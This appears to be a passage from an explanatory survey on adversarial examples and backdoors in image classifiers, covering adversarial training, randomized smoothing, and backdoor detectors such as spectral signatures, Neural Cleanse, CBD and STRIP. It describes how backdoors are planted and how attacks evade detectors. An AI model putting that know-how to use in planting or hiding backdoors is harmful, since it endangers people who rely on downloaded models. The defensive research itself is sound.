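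A victim who downloads weights sees neither the data nor the training. Many developers start from a published network and retrain only its last layers for a new task. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this by retraining the last three layers of a backdoored network for American signs on clean Swedish signs, then testing it with the original sticker. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. A network retrained from a clean original scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had lost its precise target because the Swedish classes were different, but the sticker still caused errors.

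They then edited the weights by hand. They found the neurons that responded to the sticker and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before passing the network on for retraining. Accuracy with the sticker fell further, to 45.1%, and clean accuracy dropped to 68.3%. Multiplying by 100 lowered these to 30.8% and 59.4%, and a buyer might well notice clean accuracy that low. Other attackers change weights directly without any poisoned training images, or attach a malicious extra module to the network.

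In 2017, Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular library of trained networks. They found 22 entries without a checksum, a short code that lets users check whether a file has been altered. Another network's file did not match its listed checksum. The researchers suspected an innocent oversight, but none of the 24 comments on that entry mentioned the mismatch. Even a matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the publisher posted, and the publisher could have planted the backdoor.

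### What the network learns

A backdoored network learns to link the trigger to the target class, and this link can override everything else in the image. Li, Li and colleagues showed this by adding their triggers to 1,000 images of random noise. Their two backdoored networks assigned 100% and 99.9% of these images to the target class.

The attacker does not fully control which shortcut the network learns. When Nguyen and Tran first trained a network on warped images, the attack worked well, but the network had learned to recognise tiny pixel artefacts left by the warping instead of the distortion. An existing defence could therefore easily expose the backdoor. Nguyen and Tran corrected this by warping other training images in slightly different ways and keeping their true labels, so that general traces of warping no longer predicted the target class. The new network responded to the chosen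 warp and correctly classified 93.55% of images warped in other ways.

An evasion attack moves an image across the network's decision boundary, whereas poisoning moves the boundary itself. In a clean network, a stop sign with a yellow square normally lies in the stop-sign region. Training on the poisoned examples expands the speed-limit region until it includes such images. If no clean photographs lie nearby, the boundary can move a long way there without changing how any clean photograph is classified.

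Feng and colleagues analyse how this works in the thin zone between two classes, where training images are scarce. Deep inside a class, many correctly labelled neighbours counteract a wrongly labelled example. They estimate that one relabelled example near the boundary, with few such neighbours, changes the network's parameters about ten times as much. They conclude that each added example steeply raises the chance that the network will assign the whole zone to the attacker's chosen class, while it still classifies most clean images correctly. In their experiments, an attack based on this idea usually had a success rate above 90% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, which is five images in CIFAR-10.

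The mathematical result assumes that the classes are well separated and that poisoning changes the parameters only slightly. The experiments fit the second assumption less well on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. The attack lowered the clean accuracy of conventional networks there by 2 to 8 percentage points, which is more than would be expected if the boundary had moved only where clean images are rare.

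## How are evasion attacks resisted and detected?

A defender can build a classifier that still labels altered images correctly, or try to spot altered images and reject them. Adversarial training is the most widely studied way to build such a classifier, and it has held up best when other researchers attacked it.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the photographs as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each photograph that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another, known as a min-max problem:

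minimise over Θ: the sum over all training images of [ the maximum over δ of L(F(x + δ; Θ), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in size ]

The evasion attacker solves the inner problem, and the trainer solves the outer one. If the inner maximum is small enough for a given photograph, no change within the budget can make the classifier misclassify it. In practice, nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer estimates it with PGD.

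For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 steps out of 255. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of labelled photographs and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Keep the weights Θ fixed and run seven steps of PGD, each moving every pixel value by 2, to raise the loss.
3. Give the altered photographs their original, correct labels and compute how the loss on them would change with each weight.
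4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, then throw the altered photographs away.

The trainer can't reuse the altered photographs because the attack was computed for weights that have since changed. When the same photograph comes up again, PGD starts from a new random point.

Changing the weights in step 4 also changes which δ is worst, so it isn't obvious that the step makes progress on the min-max problem. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the worst δ gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training.

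Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint features, such as the texture that measures +0.01 in cat pictures and −0.01 in dog pictures. In ordinary training, giving the texture a weight of w adds 0.01w to the score for the correct class. An attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.03 turns that contribution into −0.02w, so adversarial training pushes w towards zero. A feature that measures 0.5 would still contribute 0.47w after the same shift, so the network can keep using it. The texture was real evidence, however, and a network that ignores it will misread some ordinary pictures that it could have got right, which is one reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and would have had 95.2% with ordinary training.

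The attack used in training has to be strong enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at this budget, the network learned to classify the narrow range of images this method produces but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough, because its decision boundary must go around a small box of altered images at each photograph, not just a single point. Some small networks trained on altered images assigned every image to the same class.

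In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tested ResNet-18, a small network design, on CIFAR-10. They attacked it at a range of budgets with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Budget | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
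| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |

The hardened network's accuracy fell to 12.0% at 16/255, twice the budget used in training. Adversarial training protects against attacks near the training budget, but an attacker can choose a larger one.

### Current scores and what they cost

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests hardened classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 of 0.00% for an ordinary network, 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 65.9% for the leader.

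*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 hardened models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. On ImageNet at 4/255, half that budget, the corresponding figures were 62.12% and 78.80%. Progress has been slower on CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs in a hundred classes. The highest robust accuracy there was only 44.78% at 8/255.

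Papers on hardened models rarely report how the same network scores with ordinary training, so Bunzel looked up those scores. The hardened models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons are approximate because no score with ordinary training had been published for the exact design, so Bunzel used the score of a related design. The leading hardened models also trail the best ordinary classifiers of any design, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

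Both records were set with MeanSparse, a modification that Amini and colleagues make after adversarial training. It replaces any internal value close to its usual average with the average itself, which removes small changes made by an attacker and barely affects clean accuracy. But the gradient is zero for values in that range, so an attack that follows gradients may fail because it has no gradient to follow. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and designed an attack that takes MeanSparse into account. They ran it on the small ResNet-18, where most of the gain survived. Accuracy was 51.6% without MeanSparse, 55.5% with it under ordinary PGD, and 55.3% with it under the adaptive attack. They did not report the same test on the record-holding networks, so the safer CIFAR-10 figure is the 73.71% that the underlying network scored without MeanSparse.

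That network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. CIFAR-10 has too few photographs for adversarial training on this scale, so they added hundreds of millions of images from a generative model. Each training step begins with a ten-step attack and takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images are only 32 pixels wide. Using fewer attack steps reduces the computation, and the four main ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step attacks.

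More computation would improve robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimated that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. This forecast is weak because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, but it suggests that size alone will not solve the problem.

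Some of the remaining errors may come from the altered images rather than the classifier. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the team's best network. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named in the label, and that some of these clearly showed something else. With those 727 removed, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, so it still misclassified about a fifth of the remaining images. The reviewers were few and not independent, but the result casts doubt on the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 doesn't alter what a small picture shows.

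### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas running attacks gives only an upper limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method makes many copies of the input image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value of each copy, runs the same network on all of them and returns the most common answer.

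The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The majority answer cannot change as long as the attacker's δ has an l-2 size below the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. Suppose σ is 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, which adds heavy grain to the image. If the classifier labels 95% of noisy copies of a stop sign as "stop sign" and at most 5% as "speed limit", the radius is 0.125 × (1.645 + 1.645), or 0.41.

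The formula works because the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of x + δ form two clouds of points that largely overlap when δ is short compared with σ. A network that answers "stop sign" on 95% of the first cloud must also give that answer on much of the second. Even for the worst possible network, the share of the second cloud labelled "stop sign" is at least Φ(1.645 − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. With σ = 0.25, this lower bound is 74% for a change of size 0.25 and falls to 50% at 0.41. The guarantee doesn't depend on gradients or any particular attack, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing about the defence.

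More noise does not always increase the radius. If σ doubles to 0.5 and the network then recognises only 80% of the noisy copies, assigning the other 20% to the runner-up, the radius is 0.42, almost the same as before. Developers therefore usually train the network on noisy images as well. The radius is also limited because the program has to estimate p_A from a sample. If all of 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.993, which limits the radius to 0.62 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to 0.95, but the program must run the network 100,000 times for one photograph.

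On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers within an l-2 radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this radius allows about one colour value in nine to change by a single step out of 255. Changing every value by one step exceeds the radius, and attacks on ImageNet are usually allowed four steps. Turning a single black pixel white, a change with an l-2 size of 1.73, also exceeds it, as do stickers, patches and most changes of lighting or angle. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same within the radius, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

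### Comparing an image with a simpler version of itself

Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial images is closely related to classifying them correctly, although detection looks easier. Xu, Evans and Qi (2018) had earlier based their detector, *Feature Squeezing*, on the idea that an adversarial perturbation depends on fine detail that a classifier could do without. The detector simplifies the incoming image in one or more ways, such as reducing the number of colour levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It runs the classifier on the original and on each simplified version, and for each simplified version adds up the differences between its scores and the original's. It flags the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets on ordinary images to get an acceptable false rejection rate.

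Suppose the traffic-sign classifier returns scores of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 for a genuine stop sign before smoothing and 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02 after it. The absolute differences add up to 0.04. For an adversarial version, the scores might be 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02 before smoothing and 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03 after it, a total difference of 1.42 out of a possible 2. The detector would flag only the adversarial image at any threshold between 0.04 and 1.42.

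Reducing the number of colour levels works best on images that are nearly black and white, such as handwritten digits, where rounding to two levels removes almost any small change. It works less well on photographs, where rounding distorts the perturbation without reliably removing it. With eight levels, for example, each level is 32 steps wide, so raising values by 8 steps leaves about three-quarters of them at the same level but moves the rest up by a full 32 steps.

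An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a δ that produces the same wrong class before and after simplification. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) got past feature squeezing this way with small perturbations.

### Looking inside the network

Other detectors look at the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed measuring how the activations of clean images are spread around those of the incoming image. On a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours, while on a flat surface it quadruples it. The faster the number grows, the higher the local dimension. With distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest clean images, the estimate is:

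LID = −1 / [ the average of ln(r_i / r_k) over the k neighbours ]

If an image's four neighbours are at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the average logarithm is −0.59 and the estimate is 1.7. If the distances are instead 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, the estimate is 10.5. The second pattern is expected of an image that has been pushed away from the region where real photographs lie, since all its neighbours are then about equally far away. Ma and colleagues computed the estimate at every layer and trained a simple classifier to separate adversarial examples from clean and randomly noisy images.

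The detector relied on adversarial examples being only just across the boundary, as they were in its tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, pushed images further into the wrong class, so that the network misclassified them with high confidence. The detector failed on these images, even though the attack was not designed to lower their estimated dimension.

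### The record of broken defences

These two failures were typical. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detection methods they examined. They mainly did this by adding the detector to the attacker's objective, so that the attack searched for an image that the classifier misclassified and the detector accepted.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. All nine were said to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary far from the images. Rounding pixel values does this, for example, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues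 ran the rounding step as normal when computing the network's answer, but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. For defences that randomly changed the image, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

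By 2020 most researchers knew that they should test defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive tests. Those tests often fell short because the defence's own designers had built the attack, and had stopped too early or aimed it at the wrong part of the system.

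None of these collections is a random sample, so the counts don't give a failure rate for the whole field. But they show that passing review at a good conference did not guarantee that a defence worked. RobustBench's 2020 leaderboard also listed four published defences with robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, hardly better than an undefended network.

### How testing changed

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, researchers should use adaptive attacks, try several kinds of attack and check that each has run long enough to stop improving. AutoAttack turned part of this advice into a program that doesn't rely on the defender to choose good settings. Two of its four attacks are self-adjusting versions of PGD with different loss functions. A third searches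 for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square areas of the image and uses no gradient, so it can expose a defence that only hides the gradient.

Results from a fixed test are easy to compare across papers, but the test cannot adapt to a new defence. RobustBench's maintainers argue that adaptive tests take too much time and cannot be standardised, so they restrict the leaderboard to classifiers that a fixed test can measure fairly, which rules out defences that depend on randomness. They also foresaw that designers might tune defences to AutoAttack itself, so *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where a classifier's results against AutoAttack look too good. Newer tools try to automate the search for suspicious results. The tool described in *Auto-ART* (2026)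 looks for warning signs before the main test, such as a large gap between white-box and black-box results, and then attacks each model under several measures of perturbation size.

### Honest data and honest weights

All of this testing assumes that the training labels are correct and that nobody has tampered with the weights. Adversarial training uses the given label in both halves of the min-max problem, so if an attacker has labelled stop signs that bear a yellow square as speed-limit signs, it trains the network to make that error more reliably. Feature squeezing checks only whether the network's prediction changes when pixel values are rounded or the image is lightly smoothed. The yellow square survives both, so a backdoored network may well predict "speed limit" each time. The activation-based detector needs a set of images that the defender knows are clean.

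Randomized smoothing also depends on the network being free of backdoors, though less visibly, because its guarantee holds for any network, even a backdoored one. If a backdoored network classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a stickered stop sign as "speed limit", the formula with σ = 0.25 gives a valid certified radius of 0.58 for the attacker's chosen label.

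## How are backdoors found and removed?

Only the attacker knows the trigger, so a defender cannot test for it directly and has to look for its side effects. The side effects a defender can see depend on whether they have the training data, control the training, or have only the finished model or the incoming images.

### Searching the training data

In poisoned data, a stop sign with a yellow square has the same label as a genuine speed-limit sign, but the network relies on the square to classify the first and on the digits to classify the second. Two methods from 2018 look for this difference in the activations of a network trained on the suspect images.

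Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, borrow a statistical tool that finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most stretched. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. For all images with one label, record the activations R(x) in a late layer and subtract their average R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
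4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for every label and retrain from scratch.

If the poisoned and genuine images lie far apart, the class varies most along the line joining the two groups' averages, and the smaller group lies furthest from the overall average. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups reliably when the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/r. σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group along any direction, and r is the poisoned share of the class. The proof therefore requires a gap of at least 7.7σ when r is 10%, and 24.5σ when r is 1%. A smaller gap may be enough in practice, but the formula shows why a lightly poisoned class is harder to clean.

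The method was tested on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. With 500 images, one backdoor made the network label 99.8% of cat images containing the trigger as horses. After removal and retraining, this fell to 1.2%, compared with 0.8% for a network trained on clean data. In another test, 57 of 250 poisoned images escaped removal, yet the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The defender has to guess the largest number of images an attacker could have poisoned, because the procedure removes 1.5 times that number from every class. A guess of 500 means discarding 7,500 images to remove at most 500 poisoned ones, though this barely affected accuracy on clean images.

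Activation clustering divides the images in each class into two groups. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) compress the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per image and run k-means. K-means places two centres among the points, then repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points until the groups stop changing.

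K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a second test to tell whether one of them is poisoned. One option is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while most classes with 15% poisoned images split 85/15. A slower but more dependable test is to train a new network without the suspicious group and have it classify the images left out. It should label genuine speed-limit signs correctly, but because it has never seen the trigger, it should label most of the stickered stop signs as stop signs.

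On traffic signs with a Post-it trigger, the clustering separated poisoned from genuine images perfectly without any trusted data. But Chen and colleagues had poisoned 15% or 33% of the class, because they could not plant the backdoor with 10% or less. To repair a model, they relabelled the poisoned images with their true classes and continued training. This took 14 passes for a handwritten-digit network, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full data.

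Spectral signatures and clustering both assume that poisoned images form a distinct group inside the network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and do not show the trigger. In its test of spectral signatures, 100 of 800 images were poisoned. The defender knew which class to search and could flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes the method found none of the poisoned ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering also separates poisoned from clean images poorly when the trigger is very subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

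Spectral signatures are still used as a first filter. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them to pick out suspicious images on each device in federated learning, where many devices train one model without pooling their data.

### Controlling the training

A defender who runs the training can also watch how quickly the network learns each image. Images with a shared trigger have a shared shortcut, so their loss often falls sooner than that of ordinary photographs. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses this to train a clean model directly on poisoned data. Early in training, the program sets aside a small share of the images with the lowest loss. It continues training for a while and then "unlearns" the images it set aside by pushing their loss up:

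minimise over Θ: [average loss on the remaining images] − [average loss on the images set aside]

The program doesn't have to catch every poisoned image. If it sets aside 50 of 500 stickered stop signs, raising the loss on those 50 still weakens the association that the other 450 depend on.

The method assumes that the trigger is easier to learn than ordinary image content. A clean-label attack can break this assumption, because the network can fit the poisoned images without using the trigger. It may also set aside clean images that are easy to learn, and unlearning those damages normal classification.

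In *SoK*, a systematisation of research on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested the method with the default settings in its published code. On CIFAR-100, average clean accuracy was 79.9% with no poisoned images, 64.0% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 17.9% at 20%. On ImageNet, it was 69.7% without poisoning but 0.2% or less at every poisoning rate they tried, which leaves the classifier useless even if the defence stops the attack.

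### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the finished model and some clean images. It searches for the smallest pattern that would send every image to a given class. The pattern consists of a picture p and a mask m, which sets how strongly p covers each pixel, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. For each possible target class t, the defender solves:

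minimise over m and p: [sum of L(F((1 − m)·x + m·p; Θ), t) over the clean images] + λ‖m‖₁

The first part rewards patterns that produce the class t. The second adds up the mask values and penalises large patterns, with λ setting the balance. Making a clean traffic-sign model classify every sign as a speed limit should take a large pattern, perhaps one that covers most of the sign, whereas a small yellow square is enough in a backdoored model. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) still uses this search, running it for 300 steps per class with a small extra term that favours smooth masks.

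The defender then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask:

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the mask sizes from their median. Multiplying it by the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the ten classes of a model need masks of size 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5, which becomes 9.6 when multiplied by the constant. The index for the mask of size 12 is therefore 57/9.6, or 5.9. This is above the usual threshold of 2, so the defender would conclude that this mask's class is the target of a backdoor.

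*BELT* (2023) says that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, which overstates the likelihood. If the mask sizes of a clean ten-class model followed a normal distribution, the smallest would lie more than two standard deviations below the middle about one time in five. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) found that Neural Cleanse flagged 20% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and 40% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

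Some false alarms arise because certain patterns can make even clean models misclassify many images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect "trigger" for an unpoisoned class, much like a universal perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the pattern it reconstructed for the "airplane" class looked like an airplane.

Once the defender has a good reconstruction of the trigger, removing the backdoor is simple. The defender pastes the trigger onto clean images, keeps their true labels and trains the model on them for a while. Other repair methods use adversarial examples instead of a reconstructed trigger.

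*Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) points out that Neural Cleanse assumes one abnormally small pattern works on all images. A partial backdoor violates this assumption because its trigger works only on the source class. A faint trigger spread over the whole image is also hard for Neural Cleanse to detect, because the mask has to cover many pixels. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a CIFAR-10 model with an imperceptible trigger had a highest anomaly index of 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used triggers with adjusted opacity and kept the index below 2 on all six datasets, with 0.50 on traffic signs.

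### Pruning and fine-tuning

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network had three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, is meant to delete such neurons. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the defender removes neurons that stay dormant on clean images, stopping when accuracy on a trusted test set has fallen to a chosen limit. The defender then fine-tunes the network, training it further on clean images to recover some of the lost accuracy.

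Pruning depends on the backdoor having neurons of its own. If the trigger works through neurons that the network also needs for ordinary signs, pruning them harms normal classification. Abad and colleagues give Grond as an example of an attack that hides in the weights as well as in the images and activations.

Fine-tuning alone is unreliable too, since the sticker still caused errors after Gu and colleagues retrained part of their network on clean Swedish signs. In a stronger version, neural attention distillation, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, this cut the success rate of simple local triggers to 1% or less, but the average across all five attacks at a poisoning rate of 1% was still 33.2%. It also reduced the accuracy of models without a backdoor from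 about 80% to 68.3%, so using it on every downloaded model as a precaution would make the clean ones less accurate.

### A detector with a guarantee

CBD, Xiang and colleagues' certified backdoor detector, is guaranteed to flag certain backdoored models. Like randomized smoothing, it relies on the overlap between noisy copies of similar images. If a trigger is robust, the model assigns most noisy copies of a triggered image to the target class. If the trigger also changes the image only slightly, those copies overlap with the noisy copies of the clean image. The model must then assign many noisy copies of the clean image to the target class too, which the defender can detect without knowing the trigger.

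The defender takes one correctly classified image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each and records the share of copies that the model assigns to every class. The defender then averages each class's shares over the images and takes the largest average, which Xiang and colleagues call the local dominant probability. In a model with four classes, each class averages 0.25 if noise never changes the model's answers. If a backdoor sends 30% of the noisy copies of the other three classes to the target class, that class averages (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1)/4, or 0.475.

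To decide how large is too large, the defender trains up to 100 models of the same design on a small set of clean images and computes the same number for each. CBD raises an alarm if the inspected model's value exceeds a threshold s, set so that about 5% of these clean models lie above it. It is certain to detect a backdoor when:

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Δ is the largest l-2 size of the trigger on the chosen images, σ is the strength of the noise, and π is the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that still get the target class. Xiang and colleagues used σ = 1.14 for CIFAR-10. If π is 0.95 and s is 0.5, the guarantee at that noise strength covers triggers up to size 1.88. That includes one black pixel turned white, but not a 3×3-pixel white square on a black background, which has size 5.2.

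The guarantee applies to backdoors with one trigger and one target class, and the trigger has to work on the chosen image from every class. The defender doesn't know Δ or π for a suspect model, so a model that raises no alarm is not guaranteed to be clean. CBD also has a mathematical limit on its false alarms. This limit assumes that the small clean models tend to have higher local dominant probabilities than fully trained clean models, as they did on the four datasets tested.

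Xiang and colleagues created 50 backdoors per dataset with random triggers no larger than 0.75. On CIFAR-10, CBD caught 98% of them and its guarantee covered 98%, with false alarms on 6% of clean models. On TinyImageNet, which is harder, CBD caught 72% and its guarantee covered 40%, with false alarms on 10% of clean models. They also tested common triggers, using 20 backdoored models for each. The table gives the share each detector caught, with the share covered by CBD's guarantee in brackets.

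| Dataset and detector | False alarms | BadNets square | Faint chessboard | Blended pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, Neural Cleanse | 20% | 50% | 75% | 20% |
| Traffic signs, CBD | 0% | 75% (5%) | 95% (80%) | 80% (20%) |
| House numbers, Neural Cleanse | 40% | 80% | 100% | 95% |
| House numbers, CBD | 0% | 75% (45%) | 100% (100%) | 80% (75%) |
| CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse | 20% | 35% | 95% | 60% |
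| CIFAR-10, CBD | 0% | 50% (5%) | 100% (90%) | 45% (30%) |

CBD's guarantee rarely covers the BadNets square, because a conspicuous sticker is a large change in l-2 norm. CBD also cannot detect WaNet's subtle warping, because noise easily disrupts it. The same weakness makes WaNet vulnerable to a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, as in randomized smoothing, which sharply reduced the attack's success with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. WaNet had still worked when its images were photographed from a screen, so a trigger that survives a camera may not survive random noise.

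### Screening incoming images

STRIP overlays an incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. For each blend, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, measure how uncertain the classifier's scores p₁, p₂ and so on are, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If an ordinary stop sign blended with another sign gets scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its entropy is 1.03. A blended stop sign with the trigger sticker might still get 0.97 for "speed limit" and 0.02 and 0.01 for the other two classes, for an entropy of 0.15. STRIP averages the entropy over an image's blends and flags the image if the average is below a threshold the defender set using clean images.

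Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)*, confirmed that STRIP detected triggers perfectly on the model STRIP's designers had trained. When they changed the network design, training settings or trigger, STRIP became unstable and, with some combinations, failed completely. Their paper proposes a rival detector, which adds random noise to images instead of blending them. An invisible trigger can also defeat STRIP. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), 20 images had much the same entropy with and without the trigger, and STRIP flagged none of them.

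TED, short for topological evolution dynamics, follows an image through the network's layers. At each layer, it ranks a set of clean reference images by how close their activations are to those of the incoming image, then records the rank of the closest one from the predicted class. A genuine speed-limit sign might produce the ranks 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 over five layers. A stickered stop sign that the network labels "speed limit" might produce 60, 45, 50, 20 and 1, because it resembles other stop signs until late in the network. As *TED-LaST* explains, the defender trains an outlier detector on the rank sequences of clean images and flags any image whose sequence looks very different.

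TED uses ranks so that it can compare layers whose activations have very different scales. It assumes nothing about the trigger's shape, which helps it detect source-specific dynamic triggers and means it might also detect evasion attacks. However, it assumes that a triggered image takes an unusual path to its predicted class, and it needs enough clean images to measure that path. *TED++* (2025) changes the ranking for defenders who have very few clean images.

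*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor when a finished model is compressed by storing its weights with fewer digits. The attacker chooses which weights to round up and which to round down. TED detected this attack poorly in most tests, possibly because the small rounding changes affect the model's internal workings differently from ordinary poisoning.

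### Backdoors built to resist defences

In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that many defences depend on attackers' habits. Early attackers usually chose one small trigger and placed it away from the object's main features, partly because this made the backdoor easy to train. But an attacker can also use several triggers, spread one over the whole picture, or let it overlap with the features that identify the object. Sun and colleagues call attacks that use such triggers "evade-adaptive backdoors".

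On face-recognition networks, Neural Cleanse tended to reconstruct a face instead of the trigger. The network had been trained for much longer on faces than on the backdoor, so the search found facial features first. STRIP can fail because the picture it blends into the input can hide the trigger.

The Isolate Trigger method searches for changes that move an image out of its own class, without specifying a target class. It records which class the image ends up in and how many steps this takes. If stop signs repeatedly become classified as speed-limit signs in unusually few steps, that pair of classes is suspect. A comparison with a small model trained on clean images then helps separate the trigger from ordinary features, and the defender can make the classifier unlearn the trigger. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the method doesn't need a separate search for every possible target class, which saves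 time on models with many classes.

Sun and colleagues tested six attacks on digits, traffic signs and faces, and report that none escaped detection. They argue that attackers cannot avoid detection in the long run because every backdoor must have a trigger, but the search may not find that trigger. It may instead find a natural weakness, which their method also detects and repairs. Fixing such a weakness is useful, but finding one is not evidence that somebody tampered with the model.

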